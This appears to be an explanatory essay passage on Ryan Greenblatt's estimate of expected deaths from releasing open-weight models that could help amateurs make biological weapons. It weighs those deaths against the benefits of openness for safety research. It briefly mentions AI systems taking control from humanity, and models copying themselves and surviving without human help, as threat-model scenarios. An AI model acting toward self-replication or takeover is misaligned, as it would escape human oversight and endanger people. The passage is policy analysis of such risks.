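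Arguments about marginal risk don't show how bad the total might be. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried to estimate the total in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). Greenblatt guessed that releasing open models able to give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-protected closed models had that ability.

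"In expectation" means averaged over all the ways things could turn out. Most years would bring no deaths from this cause, and nearly all of the average comes from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt put the toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million, so

100,000 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 0.33%

That is one additional pandemic of this size every 300 years. Greenblatt's own figure for the added risk was "somewhat more than 0.1% per year", which at 30 million deaths per pandemic would give only somewhat more than 30,000 deaths a year. The two figures agree if "somewhat more" means about three times as much, or if the average pandemic is worse than COVID-19. If the average pandemic killed 100 million people, 0.1% would be enough. Greenblatt stressed that the worst cases account for much of the risk.

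The estimate is a judgement that Greenblatt called very uncertain. It depends most on how many people with at least a little competence would attempt such an attack, and publicity about a first attack could raise that number. It also applies only to models that have crossed the threshold, and the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that mid-2025 models had crossed it.

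If the estimate is roughly right, delaying the first such release by three months would save about 25,000 lives in expectation, so even brief restraint by the leading developer would matter. Greenblatt valued the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that openness would justify that cost on economic grounds alone. To do so, it would have to make the economy about 0.1% to 1% larger than offering the same model as a closed service would.

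Yet Greenblatt would not campaign against these releases, because he judged that their benefits probably saved more lives than would be lost to the added biological risk. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies study how to keep AI systems under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He gave these benefits so much weight because he put the chance that AI systems take control from humanity at about 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of people through takeover and other causes.

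This conclusion depends heavily on the larger danger. One hundred thousand people are about 0.0012% of the world's population, so if a year of open releases lowered Greenblatt's 20% by 0.0012 percentage points, the releases would prevent as many deaths as they caused. But an increase of the same size would double the harm, and Greenblatt acknowledged that open models might also speed up dangerous AI development. Nobody can measure effects that small. Readers who think a takeover is unlikely, or who expect governments and companies to handle it well, have reason to give the immediate deaths much more weight.

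Greenblatt expected open releases to become harmful once models could greatly accelerate AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or speed up the development of new biological weapons. A developer in late 2026 therefore cannot cite his 2025 conclusion without showing that its model lacks those capabilities. He also thought the benefits of open releases would shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

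Greenblatt still called it unacceptable for a company not to test its models properly for this danger, and he supported public criticism of shoddy tests, poorly justified thresholds and broken promises. He wanted companies that publish such models to filter virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk to a half or a third of its level, and to press for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If a company wanted to weaken its commitments, he thought it should make the case publicly and admit the real downsides.

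A critic can think that Meta's weapons-planning trial could not support its conclusion and that Meta was still right to publish Llama 3.1. Likewise, pointing to the benefits of openness does not answer a criticism of a developer's tests. If those benefits are the developer's real reason for publishing a dangerous model, it can say so and let others judge whether they justify the risk.
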